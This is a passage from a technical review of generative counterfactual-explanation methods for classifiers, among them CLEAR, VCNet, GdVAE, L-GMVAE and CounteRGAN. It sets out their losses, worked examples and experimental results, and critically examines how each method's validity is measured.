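| OULAD (online students) | 32,593 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | 0.664 | 1.000 |
| Student (exam results) | 649 | 0.491 | 1.000 |
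| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| Titanic (survival) | 891 | 0.376 | 1.000 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the low rates to categorical features, which dominate in Adult, Student and Titanic. That cannot explain the breast-cancer result, since all 30 features in that data set are continuous. Data set size may also matter, since the three lowest rates come from the three data sets with fewer than 1,000 records, which give a generator few examples to learn from. C-CHVAE depends less on what its network has learned because it queries the classifier repeatedly.

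Some of the valid counterfactuals also depended on changes to continuous features that were too small to matter to a user. When Guo and colleagues undid those changes, the generator's validity on Adult fell from 0.664 to 0.348. Their own system, CounterNet, trains the generator and the classifier together. It reached a validity of at least 0.987 on all six data sets, but it can only explain the classifier trained with it.

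Other researchers still build on the same loss. *RealAC* (2025) keeps the label, distance and Kullback–Leibler terms and adds one for fixed features and another for the relationships between features. *FCx* adds terms for sparsity (changing few features) and density. *AVCG* (2026) trains its generator against many plausible classifiers instead of one, so that its counterfactuals are more likely to remain valid after the classifier is retrained.

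### How CLEAR generates a graph

In *CLEAR*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied the substitution to graphs. They objected that existing graph methods either tried possible edits one by one or solved a new optimisation problem for every graph. In their example, a graph of people and collaborations represents a research team whose grant application has failed, and the counterfactual might have more collaborations.

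CLEAR's encoder receives the graph G and the desired label Y\*. A graph convolution combines each vertex's features with those of its neighbours. The encoder then averages over all vertices to get one vector for the whole graph, and uses it to compute the mean and variance of Q(Z | G, Y\*), a normal distribution over codes.

The prior is also a normal distribution, but its mean and variance depend on the desired label and are learned by small networks during training. A plain variational autoencoder penalises every code distribution for moving away from zero. If CLEAR learns a prior centred on 1 for "approved", a code distribution centred on 1 gets no penalty for its mean when that is the desired label, whereas under a standard normal prior the penalty would be 0.5 per coordinate. Each label can therefore have its own region of the latent space.

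The decoder takes a code Z and the label Y\* and outputs new vertex features and a table of edge probabilities, Â. A Bernoulli draw for each pair of vertices then turns the table into a graph, so a pair with probability 0.9 gets an edge in about nine draws out of ten. The decoder outputs probabilities because gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a probability can change slightly, whereas an edge is either present or absent.

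The loss for the basic version is:

E[d(G, G′) + α l(f(G′), Y\*)] + KL(Q(Z | G, Y\*) ‖ P(Z | Y\*))

where G′ is the counterfactual, l is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for the desired label, and α is 5 in the experiments. The distance d has one part for edges and another, with ten times the weight, for vertex features. For edges it uses cross-entropy. If the original graph contains an edge, giving it a probability of 0.9 costs −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30.

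CLEAR has to match the generated vertices to the original ones before computing this distance. The encoder's average doesn't depend on the order of the vertices, so the code doesn't contain that order. Prado-Romero and colleagues also describe this matching as necessary.

Ma and colleagues assume only that they can get the classifier's prediction for any graph. But here too, training by gradient descent needs the classifier's gradients or a differentiable substitute for the classifier.

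### The auxiliary variable

The full version of CLEAR is also designed to respect cause and effect. Suppose that more collaboration improves a team's culture. Culture doesn't affect the grant decision, so a generator that makes the smallest change will add collaborations and leave the culture unchanged. Ma and colleagues count this as a mistake, because a real team's culture would improve too.

Unlike Mahajan and colleagues, they do not want to write down the causal rules. Since different causal models can produce the same data, they use an additional observed variable S, such as a time index, which carries information about the hidden causes. Research on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden sources from their mixtures, has shown that such a variable can make a variational autoencoder's codes easier to identify. This requires the coordinates of the code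 to be independent of each other once S is known.

The encoder and the prior take S as an extra input, becoming Q(Z | G, S, Y\*) and P(Z | S, Y\*). The rest of the loss does not change. If Z then captures the hidden causes, the decoder can keep them fixed while it changes the collaborations, and the culture should change accordingly.

### Two sources of randomness

CLEAR can produce different counterfactuals for the same graph because it randomly draws a code Z and then each edge. A new Z changes the whole table of edge probabilities, so many edges can change in a coordinated way. Separate Bernoulli draws then decide each edge, so two graphs drawn from the same table differ only by chance, and one may lack an edge that the label depends on.

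For a given input graph, the probability that a counterfactual is valid is therefore:

P(valid) = E over Z [ P(f(G′) = Y\* | Z) ]

where the inner probability covers the edge draws. Training lowers an average penalty, which is not the same as raising this probability to 1. Suppose the classifier gives the desired label a probability of 0.98 for nine draws out of ten and 0.40 for the tenth. The average label penalty is then only 0.11, yet one draw in ten is invalid. With two classes, an invalid draw costs at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average of 0.11 guarantees only that no more than about 16% of draws are invalid. That guarantee also covers only the graphs used in training.

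Drawing the edges can cause failures that the training loss does not measure, because CLEAR computes the edge distance from the probabilities in Â, not from the graph it finally draws. The label penalty has a similar problem. No gradient passes through a draw of 0 or 1, so training with ordinary backpropagation requires running the classifier on the probabilities themselves or on a smooth substitute for the draw.

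In the earlier example, the graph has three vertices in a line and the classifier detects cycles. Suppose the decoder gives the two existing edges a probability of 0.95 each and the missing edge 0.9. If the classifier receives these probabilities as edge weights, its input is very close to a triangle. But a graph sampled from them contains all three edges with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 81%, so about one sample in five has no cycle. If a label depended on ten edges with a probability of 0.95 each, all ten would be present in only 60% of samples.

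The distance penalty makes such failures more likely, because it discourages any change beyond what the label requires. Ma and colleagues found that the basic version placed its counterfactuals close to the decision boundary. In their synthetic data, the label depends on the average number of connections within a group of ten vertices, and one edge changes that average by at most 0.2. If the decoder gives each of the 45 possible edges in the group a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the number of edges drawn has a standard deviation of about two. A counterfactual only one or two edges past the boundary will therefore often fall back across it.

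A user could avoid the randomness by decoding the mean code and keeping every edge with a probability above 0.5. This always gives the same counterfactual, but that counterfactual may be invalid.

### CLEAR's own results

Ma and colleagues tested CLEAR on three data sets. Community contains 10,000 artificial graphs, each with two groups of ten vertices. Ogbg-molhiv contains about 32,000 molecules, and IMDB-M contains 1,160 networks of actors who appeared in films together. For each data set, the researchers simulated the labels, one causal relationship and a suitable variable S.

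They drew three counterfactuals per graph and measured validity as the fraction of all draws that were valid, so a graph with one valid counterfactual in three scores 0.33, even though a user who checked all three would find it. The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If they are spread evenly across graphs, a second draw will usually help, but if they all come from a few difficult graphs, it may not.

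Because the rival methods were slow, the comparison used only 20 test graphs per data set, which gave 60 counterfactuals in each of ten runs. CF-GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each graph to remove edges, and MEG uses reinforcement learning to choose a series of edits.

| Data set | Method | Validity | Edge similarity | Causal rule satisfied | Seconds per counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
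| Community | CLEAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 25.14 |
| | MEG | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.29 |
| Ogbg-molhiv | CLEAR | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 27.93 |
| | MEG | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 22.39 |
| IMDB-M | CLEAR | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 22.21 |
| | MEG | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 24.12 |

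CLEAR is far faster, though the times exclude its training, which ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Its lead in validity is less impressive than it looks, because it is large only on the molecules. Ma and colleagues generated the label there from an artificial number attached to each atom, not from chemistry. CF-GNNExplainer can change only edges and cannot directly alter that number, which probably explains its score of 0.54. On the other two data sets, the label depends on the edges, and CLEAR leads CF-GNNExplainer by only four points on one and one point on the other.

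Edge similarity is the share of entries in the adjacency matrix that stay the same. A Community graph has on average 45 of 190 possible edges, so deleting every edge would still score about 0.76. CLEAR's score of 0.77 is hardly better. On the molecules, deleting every edge would score about 0.89, compared with CLEAR's 0.95.

CLEAR satisfied the causal rule more often than any other method, but roughly a third of its counterfactuals still broke it. Each rule concerns whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes, so guessing gets it right about half the time, and random edits scored 0.52 on Community. Removing S lowered the causal score, which suggests that S helps. However, S was simulated in these tests to reveal the range of the hidden cause, and real data may not include such an informative variable.

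When Ma and colleagues removed the label penalty from the loss, validity dropped sharply, so the autoencoder's structure evidently does little to produce valid counterfactuals without the classifier's guidance. Ma and colleagues left diversity and closeness to real data for future work, and no term in the loss encourages the three draws to differ.

### GCFX: discrete codes and whole-model explanations

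In *GCFX*, Hu and Liu (2026) use a trained generator to explain a whole model instead of a single decision. They look for a small set of counterfactual graphs, chosen so that as many inputs as possible are close to at least one of them. For a molecule classifier, the result would be a short list of structures that show what generally changes its prediction.

The generator replaces the continuous code with a codebook of 1,024 vectors. An encoder computes a vector for each vertex, and the generator swaps it for the nearest codebook entry. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so during training the gradient skips this step and passes straight to the encoder. Each entry comes to represent a local pattern in the graph. Since every vertex keeps its own code, the loss can compare each vertex directly with its original.

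Hu and Liu also restore some of the reconstruction that the earlier methods dropped. One encoder receives the graph with its actual label, and the decoder must rebuild the original. A second encoder receives the same graph with the opposite label, and the decoder must produce a graph close to the original that the classifier labels differently. Both tasks use the same codebook and decoder, so the parts that build the counterfactual also learn from real graphs.

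The candidates vary because the decoder initialises the edges with noise and GCFX draws the adjacency matrix repeatedly; the codes are not random. GCFX generates several candidates per input, ranks them, and adds them to the final set one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most additional inputs. The final set has 20 graphs for the synthetic data and 50 for each molecule dataset.

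The comparison includes GCFExplainer, which finds its candidates by a random walk through edits, and CLEAR with a similar selection step added. Coverage is the share of inputs that lie within a fixed distance of at least one graph in the set. Cost, in brackets, is the typical distance from an input to the nearest graph in the set, based on estimated graph edit distances.

| Data set | GCFX | GCFExplainer | CLEAR with selection |
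|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 41.3% (0.11) | 33.2% (0.13) | 20.4% (0.23) |
| Mutagenicity | 59.8% (0.19) | 53.3% (0.15) | 23.7% (0.25) |
| AIDS | 31.9% (0.21) | 27.3% (0.17) | 11.4% (0.28) |
| BBBP (blood–brain barrier) | 29.9% (0.18) | 28.8% (0.16) | 13.8% (0.26) |

GCFX has the highest coverage on every dataset, though it leads by only about one percentage point on BBBP. GCFExplainer has lower costs on all three molecule datasets. CLEAR does worst on both measures. Hu and Liu observe that CLEAR changes its inputs too much and tends to produce sparse or even disconnected graphs, including molecules that make no chemical sense. This fits the edge-similarity scores in CLEAR's own tests, where a nearly empty graph could have matched its score on the Community dataset.

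GCFX also scored highest on what Hu and Liu call validity, at 1.15 to 1.31, compared with 1.09 to 1.27 for CLEAR and 1.05 to 1.12 for GCFExplainer. Each score is an average of the classifier's probability for the desired label divided by its probability for the other label, capped at 1.5, rather than the share of counterfactuals that are valid. If half the graphs in a set score 1.5 and the other half are invalid at 0.9, the set averages 1.2, so a score above 1 does not show that every graph is valid.

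The ranking step uses the same ratio, so GCFX has to query the classifier about every candidate after training. Its generator can produce counterfactuals without queries, but the explanation a user receives depends on the ranking queries.

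## Variational autoencoders that separate the classes in latent space

A generator trained with a penalty for wrong labels, such as CLEAR, usually produces valid counterfactuals, but identifying the invalid ones requires querying the classifier. Some researchers try to get validity from the structure of the latent space instead. If training gives each label a known location in that space, an explainer can decode directly from the location for "approved", without searching or drawing several codes to find one that works.

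VCNet excludes the label from the latent code and gives it to the decoder separately, so the explainer changes the label and keeps the code fixed. In GdVAE and L-GMVAE, the code's position in latent space reflects the label, so the explainer has to move the code. VCNet and GdVAE train their own classifier along with the autoencoder, whereas L-GMVAE explains an existing classifier.

### Training the predictor and the explainer together

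VCNet builds on CounterNet, which Guo and colleagues designed for companies that train their own models and are legally required to explain the models' decisions. Such a company can build the classifier and the explainer together. An explainer added later cannot influence the decision boundary, which Guo and colleagues argue makes it harder to find counterfactuals that are both close and valid.

CounterNet's encoder compresses a record into a code, and a predictor network computes the label from that code. A generator network receives the code together with the predictor's last internal layer, which carries information about the decision boundary, and outputs the counterfactual. Training combines three squared errors:

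(y − f(x))², (f(x) − (1 − f(x′)))² and (x − x′)²

The first term measures the accuracy of the predictions. The middle term pushes the counterfactual's score toward one minus the original score, so an applicant who scores 0.2 should get a counterfactual that scores 0.8, while one who scores 0.45 needs only 0.55. The last term keeps the counterfactual close to the original input. CounterNet computes the middle term by passing each counterfactual back through the encoder and the predictor, a loop that Guo and colleagues remove after training.

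The errors are hard to reduce together, because a counterfactual that stays close to x tends to keep x's label. CounterNet therefore needs a training procedure that updates different parts of the network in turn. Its loss also has no term that compares a counterfactual with real records of the desired class.

### VCNet: the same code with the other label

Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *VCNet* by training a conditional variational autoencoder only to reconstruct its input records, without using counterfactuals. The encoder and decoder both receive the label as an extra input.

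A few shared layers first turn the record x into an internal vector h. The predictor turns h into a list of class probabilities, p̂. The encoder receives h and p̂ and outputs a distribution over codes, and the decoder rebuilds the record from a code z and the same p̂. The loss for one record is:

λ₁ KL(q(z|h, p̂) ‖ p(z)) − λ₃ E[log p(x|z, p̂)] + λ₂ H(y, p̂)

where H is the cross-entropy between the true label and the prediction, and the λs are weights. The first two terms are the usual ones for an autoencoder and the third trains the predictor. Ordinary gradient descent is enough to minimise the sum.

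To explain a refusal, VCNet encodes the applicant's data together with her predicted class probabilities, say 0.8 for "refused" and 0.2 for "approved". It then decodes the same latent code with the probabilities changed to 0 for "refused" and 1 for "approved". With more than two classes, it swaps the two highest probabilities, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

This works only if the code contains little information about the label. The Kullback–Leibler term encourages this by pulling the codes of every class towards the same standard normal distribution. The term penalizes information in the code, and the decoder already receives the label as an input, so the code doesn't need to include the label. The code should then keep what the classes have in common, such as the slant of the handwriting. For example, decoding a slanted 1 as a 7 then gives a slanted 7.

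Guyomard and colleagues tested the idea on artificial records with eight features and three classes. Decoding a record with a new label produced a record that resembled the new class, whichever class the original came from. They also shifted the codes at random before decoding. For two pairs of classes, larger shifts produced counterfactuals further from the original, as they had hoped. For the third pair, larger shifts reduced the distance, so the unshifted code had not given the closest counterfactual.

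They then compared VCNet with CounterNet on six tabular data sets. They measured realism as the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real record with the same predicted label, divided by the average distance between such records, so lower is better. The middle column of the table shows a version of VCNet that trains the predictor first, then freezes it and trains the autoencoder.

| Data set | Validity: VCNet | Validity: CounterNet | Validity: VCNet, frozen predictor | Realism: VCNet | Realism: CounterNet |
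|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| OULAD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| HELOC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Student | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Titanic | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

VCNet's validity is impressive for a network trained without any counterfactuals. Its two imperfect scores come from small data sets whose features are almost all categorical. It achieved perfect validity on the breast-cancer data set, which is even smaller but has only continuous features.

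VCNet's counterfactuals were more realistic than CounterNet's on all six data sets, but on five of them they also required larger changes. On the breast-cancer data, the average distance was 5.27 for VCNet and 1.51 for CounterNet. The changes are larger because VCNet has its decoder generate a record that is certain to get the desired label. Such a record tends to lie well inside the class, whereas CounterNet moves a borderline applicant only slightly past the boundary.

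Joint training is essential, because validity fell on every data set, to between 0.38 and 0.84, when the predictor was frozen. In joint training, the reconstruction error also adjusts the layers that the predictor uses, so the predictor and the decoder can learn a shared meaning for each label. Mahajan and colleagues' generator, which also explains a fixed classifier, gave similarly uneven results on the same six data sets.

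Guyomard and colleagues base their claim that VCNet is fast on its design, which produces a counterfactual in one pass through the network, with no optimisation for the individual applicant. They also tested it on handwritten digits, where it reached a validity of 0.99 and a classification accuracy of 98%, and its counterfactuals often kept the slant of the original digit.

The original VCNet cannot hold a feature fixed, because the decoder rewrites the whole record, including the applicant's age. CounterNet deals with this by restoring the original values afterwards. Zhang and colleagues object that the patched record may be unlike any in the data. It may also lose the desired label, because the patch is applied after the network has run. In *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations*, Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2026) extend VCNet with ImmutableVCNet, a version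 for features that cannot change. They compared it with the original VCNet and a range of other methods, and report high validity, shorter computing times and clear gains in realism.

### GdVAE: a counterfactual from a formula

*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, by Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), builds its classifier from a model of where the classes divide in latent space, which VCNet lacks. For each class, GdVAE learns a normal distribution over latent codes, whose mean serves as the class prototype. It classifies a new code by comparing how probable the code is under each distribution, weighted by how common each class is.

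If the distributions for two labels have the same covariance matrix Σ, the squared terms cancel and the comparison becomes linear:

f(z) = log p(approved|z) − log p(refused|z) = wᵀz + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_approved − μ_refused)

The constant b depends on the means, the covariance and the frequency of each label. The boundary is the flat surface where f(z) = 0. A user who wants an approval probability of p needs a code with f(z′) = δ, where δ = log(p/(1 − p)). The nearest such code is:

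z′ = z + κw, with κ = (δ − wᵀz − b) / (wᵀw)

Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The approved prototype is at (2, 1) and the refused one at (−2, −1), and both labels are equally common. Then w = (4, 2) and b = 0. An applicant whose code is (−1, 0.5) has f(z) = −4 + 1 = −3, which gives an approval probability of 4.7%.

For a code on the boundary, δ is 0 and κ is 3/20, or 0.15. The new code is (−1, 0.5) + 0.15 × (4, 2) = (−0.4, 0.8), where f is −1.6 + 1.6 = 0. For an approval probability of 90%, δ is log 9, or 2.20, so κ is 0.26 and the new code is about (0.04, 1.02). The decoder then turns that code into a record. C-CHVAE might need thousands of queries to find a code on the right side of the boundary, whereas here it can be calculated directly.

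When the coordinates have different variances, a second version of the formula moves along Σw instead of w, which produces larger changes in the coordinates that normally vary most. A third version moves straight toward the other prototype. In the example, it crosses the boundary at (−0.31, 0.62) after moving 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the shortest route.

The path to the prototype gives a suggestion less tailored to the individual, but it reveals more about the classifier as a whole. In a classifier trained to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, the prototypes looked female, which suggested a bias. The classifier was in fact slightly less accurate for men (89.9%) than for women (91.1%).

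### L-GMVAE: a path to a fixed centre

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, apply the same idea to a classifier already in use. They query the classifier for its predicted label on every training record and fit their autoencoder, L-GMVAE, to those labels instead of the true ones. Because they need only the predicted labels, the classifier can be a random forest.

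CLEAR's prior gives each label one region of the latent space, while L-GMVAE gives it several. Each region is a normal distribution with its own learned centre, and in the main experiments each label had five. If c is the region and y the classifier's label, training maximises a weighted version of:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(c|x, y) ‖ p(c|y)) − KL(q(z|x, c, y) ‖ p(z|c))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second spreads the records over all the regions that belong to their label. The third pulls each code towards the centre of its region. The decoder receives only the code z, so z must contain everything needed for reconstruction, including whatever distinguishes approved applicants from refused ones.

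A separate procedure called LAPACE generates the counterfactuals. It encodes the refused applicant as z, takes the centre m of an "approved" region, and decodes points along the straight line between them:

z_τ = (1 − τ)z + τm, with τ rising from 0 to 1

Early points on the path resemble the applicant, and later ones resemble a typical approved customer. LAPACE draws a path to each of the five centres, so the applicant gets several options.

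Finding the first approved point on a path requires querying the classifier. In an example with handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues decoded 21 points per path. Testing all of them on five paths would take 105 queries, which is still a search, though very short.

The end points, by contrast, are the same for everyone. A model with two labels and five centres for each has ten centres in total, so ten queries are enough to check them all, and the results hold for every future applicant until the classifier changes. But all refused applicants get the same five counterfactuals, however much the applicants differ. Jiang and colleagues present this as perfect robustness to small changes in the input, though any method that gave every refused applicant the same fixed list would be equally robust.

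Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on four data sets (HELOC, Adult, wine quality and the COMPAS data on reoffending), each with a random forest and a neural network. The classifiers gave the intended label to all the decoded centres. For each classifier, they explained five samples of 100 inputs, using the first valid point on each path, the centre, and the point halfway between them in latent space. All three were always valid counterfactuals, as were those from every rival method except DiCE. LAPACE had the best plausibility on all data sets and was faster than every method except one that returns the nearest suitable training record. Nearest-neighbour methods did better on proximity.

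LAPACE can also respect limits on individual features. If a decoded point breaks a limit, the method adjusts the point's latent code by gradient descent until the point complies. With five random limits per applicant on the HELOC and wine data, every applicant's paths contained at least one valid point that met all the limits. The adjustment changes the record, so an earlier check of the centre no longer applies to the adjusted record.

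### Where the guarantee stops

In GdVAE, the formula guarantees that the new code z′ has the requested probability. The user, however, receives the decoded record. To classify that record, the model has to encode it again, and the encoder does not exactly reverse the decoder. With e for the encoder and g for the decoder, a counterfactual on the right side of the linear boundary is sure to keep its label if:

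‖e(g(z′)) − z′‖ < |f(z′)| / ‖w‖

The left side is the round-trip error, and the right side is the distance from the code to the boundary. In the example, the code for a 90% approval probability lies 2.20/4.47 = 0.49 from the boundary, so a larger error in the wrong direction would turn the approval back into a refusal. Raising the target to 99% widens the margin to 1.03, but it also increases the total move from 1.16 to 1.70, which makes the suggestion more demanding for the applicant.

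Haselhoff and colleagues reduced the round-trip error by adding a training term that compares the intended code with the one the encoder recovers. They measured the remaining error by requesting probabilities from 5% to 95% in five-point steps, decoding each resulting code and classifying the image. With the Σw version of the formula, the root-mean-square error was about 9 percentage points for images of the digits 0 and 1. For smiles in CelebA it was about 19 points, which is enough to take a requested 60% below 50%.

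Progressive Exaggeration, adapted to explain the same classifier, had a smaller error on CelebA, about 11 points. Its images were much less realistic, however, with a Fréchet distance of 192 against 86. Haselhoff and colleagues found that no method was best on every measure, and that realism tended to fall as the match with the requested probability improved.

Barbera and Passerini make the strongest claim in *Interpretable and Efficient Counterfactual Generation with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders*, where they say that their method removes any problem of validity. They separate the part of the code that determines the label from the rest, and assign each code the label of the nearest class centre. To build a counterfactual, they replace the label part with a weighted average of codes from the target class's region and leave the rest unchanged. The codes nearest to one centre form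 a convex region, so the average stays in the target region and gets the target label.

That fixes the label of the code, and Barbera and Passerini report 100% validity on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. But an image's label can change from one encoding to the next. The classifier was right for 90.5% of test images when it used the mean code and for 86.3% when it used one random draw from the encoder's distribution, so at least 4% of the images got a different label from the draw than from the mean. Encoding a counterfactual near the boundary again could change its label in the same way. The method is also slow for one that avoids optimisation. It takes about 2.2 seconds per counterfactual because it estimates its averages by sampling.

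An external classifier adds another possible source of error, because its decision boundary may not match the one in latent space. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on successful training, and that the labels of the decoded centres must be checked with the original classifier. A valid centre also doesn't guarantee that the region around it is valid. Jiang and colleagues trained new random forests on artificial records from L-GMVAE to predict the original classifier's labels. On HELOC and wine quality, these forests were at most about three percentage points less accurate than forests trained on real records. On Adult, which has more categorical features, the gap was about 13 points, although every centre was valid.

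Querying the classifier once for each finished record would catch all these errors. With VCNet and GdVAE this would also be easy, because whoever runs the explainer already has the classifier.

### The price of a new predictor

A bank that adopts VCNet or GdVAE gets a new classifier along with the explainer. The counterfactuals show what would change the new classifier's decision, so they are of little use to an applicant whom the old classifier refused. Outside auditors cannot use these methods unless the bank replaces its model. If the bank retrains the classifier, it has to retrain the explainer too.

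Joint training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on tabular data. Guyomard and colleagues found that their predictor did about as well when trained jointly as when trained alone, although CounterNet was up to two points more accurate. GdVAE was nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier with the same network design on handwritten digits and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 65.1%, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary classifier.

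*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes how the classifier is trained, without adding an autoencoder. During training, a gradient search repeatedly generates counterfactuals for the classifier. The training loss makes real records of the target class more probable under the model and the generated counterfactuals less probable. These two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real records. A simple search should then find plausible counterfactuals for the trained classifier, but the bank still has to run that search for every applicant.

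## Adversarial networks that produce counterfactuals in one pass

Adversarial training can compare generated counterfactuals with real approved applicants, and it can do so for a classifier already in use. Mahajan and colleagues' generator lacks this comparison, and VCNet and GdVAE can explain only a classifier trained with them. During adversarial training, the discriminator's gradient moves the generated record towards real data, while the classifier's gradient moves it across the decision boundary.

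The generator needs gradients from both the classifier and the discriminator, because it could learn to produce adversarial examples with the classifier alone and could return any realistic record, including the refused applicant's own, with the discriminator alone. When the discriminator's real training records include only approved applicants, the generator has to imitate the target class, whereas a typical refused applicant would pass as real if those records included everyone in the data.

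### CounteRGAN: generating the change

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, train the generator to output a residual, meaning the change itself, instead of a complete record. For the applicant who earns £30,000, the residual might be +£15,000 for income and zero for everything else. The counterfactual is x′ = x + G(x). Training solves:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + E[log(1 − s(x + G(x)))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

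where s is the classifier's probability for the desired label. The terms with D are the usual adversarial game, with x + G(x) as the generated record. The term with s falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the desired label. The α term favours changing few features, and the β term discourages large changes.

In this version the discriminator's real records come from all classes, so it rewards realism in general and leaves the choice of class to the classifier term. Training also needs gradients through the classifier. For classifiers without accessible gradients, Nemirovsky and colleagues drop the classifier term and weight the real records instead:

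Σ s(xᵢ) log D(xᵢ) / Σ s(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ log(1 − D(xᵢ + G(xᵢ))) + the same penalties

A customer with an approval probability of 0.9 now counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The discriminator therefore learns mainly from people the classifier would approve, and the generator has to imitate them.

This version needs few queries because the weights depend only on real records. If the developer stores the scores, one query per training record is enough, or 60,000 queries for 60,000 training images. But the classifier isn't run on generated records during training, so the loss doesn't measure whether the counterfactuals are valid.

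Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator and a flexible enough generator, the outputs follow a distribution proportional to s(x) × p_data(x). This distribution can include invalid counterfactuals. Suppose the data contain two equally common kinds of applicant, whom the classifier approves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The generator should then produce the first kind 75% of the time and the second kind 25% of the time, although the classifier refuses the second kind. The proof also leaves out the penalties on the size of the change, and it describes the overall distribution of outputs, not how close each output is to the applicant it was generated for.

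### Digits, diabetes and reoffending

Nemirovsky and colleagues tested CounteRGAN on three data sets. The first was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where each method had to turn all 10,000 test images into 4s. The second contained medical records of 768 people, some with diabetes. The third was COMPAS, which covered 7,214 arrests in Florida, and the classifier predicted who would not reoffend.

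They compared it with a gradient search based on Wachter and colleagues' method, a search that also moves towards a prototype of the target class, and an ordinary adversarial network that outputs complete records. Prediction gain is the average rise in the classifier's probability for the desired label. To measure realism, they trained an autoencoder on real data and recorded its error in reconstructing each counterfactual; lower error is better. The table gives the results for classifiers with accessible gradients.

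| Data set | Method | Prediction gain | Reconstruction error | Total change | Milliseconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient search | 0.83 | 4.56 | 20.6 | 4,130 |
| | Prototype search | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54.2 | 5,360 |
| | Ordinary adversarial network | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152.0 | 13 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.5 | 13 |
| Diabetes | Gradient search | 0.15 | 2.20 | 1.6 | 1,196 |
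| | Prototype search | 0.13 | 2.03 | 1.1 | 3,212 |
| | Ordinary adversarial network | 0.15 | 3.33 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.33 | 1.79 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| COMPAS | Gradient search | 0.38 | 1.60 | 2.1 | 1,705 |
| | Prototype search | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 3,312 |
| | Ordinary adversarial network | 0.29 | 0.57 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| | CounteRGAN | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

CounteRGAN does well on the digits. About a tenth of the test images are already 4s and have almost nothing to gain, so the highest possible average gain is roughly 0.9. Its images are also nearly as easy to reconstruct as real ones, which average 3.89. On the diabetes data it has the largest gain and the best realism, but the changes it proposes for patients are at least four times as large as those the searches propose. On COMPAS it barely changes the classifier's output.

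The version that needs only scores reached a gain of 0.85 on MNIST, compared with 0.45 and 0.41 for searches that had to estimate the gradients. However, its images were less realistic, with an error of 4.37 compared with 3.94 and 3.58 for the searches.

Prediction gain is a poor substitute for validity. A gain of 0.40, from 0.05 to 0.45, leaves the label unchanged, while a gain of 0.10, from 0.45 to 0.55, flips it. The average gain of 0.07 on COMPAS also includes people whom the classifier already expected not to reoffend, so it cannot be converted into a share of valid counterfactuals.

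The methods produced different counterfactuals for one COMPAS defendant, a 24-year-old with three prior offences and a predicted probability of 0.36 of not reoffending. The gradient search subtracted nine prior offences, which left him with minus six. CounteRGAN made him six years older with two fewer prior offences, which raised the probability to 0.71. The version without gradients made him twelve years older, replaced a cannabis charge with a cocaine charge and changed his race to Caucasian, which raised it to 0.54. Nobody could act on that suggestion, but Nemirovsky and colleagues regard the change of race as a sign that the classifier is probably biased.

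CounteRGAN was between about 300 and 9,000 times faster per item than the searches, not counting its training. The conference version, *CounteRGAN* (2022), reports a speedup of two to seven orders of magnitude. The upper figure appears to come from an error in the preprint's batch times, which include 302 million seconds for 10,000 images that took about 30 seconds each. The correct total is about 302,000 seconds, which is less than four orders of magnitude more than CounteRGAN's 45 seconds.

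Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) independently measured the missing validity rates in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*. They trained CounteRGAN to turn MNIST digits into an 8. Only 15% of its counterfactuals were valid when the originals were all 1s, and 47% when they were 0s, 3s, 4s, 5s and 9s. In both tests, all the counterfactuals from REVISE, which queries the classifier at every step of its search, were valid. Adding slightly more noise to the originals lowered CounteRGAN's validity to 9% for the 1s and 36% for the mixed digits.

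These rates are hard to reconcile with an average gain of 0.80, but the two experiments used different target digits and separately trained networks. An 8 needs far more ink than a 1, so the penalty on large changes may have limited the generator in the harder case. The original results do not necessarily hold for a new pair of classes.

### A generator conditioned on both labels

Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the generator more information. It receives the record x, the classifier's current prediction f(x), the desired label y′ and, optionally, random noise z. It can output either a residual or a complete record. For images, the training loss is the average of:

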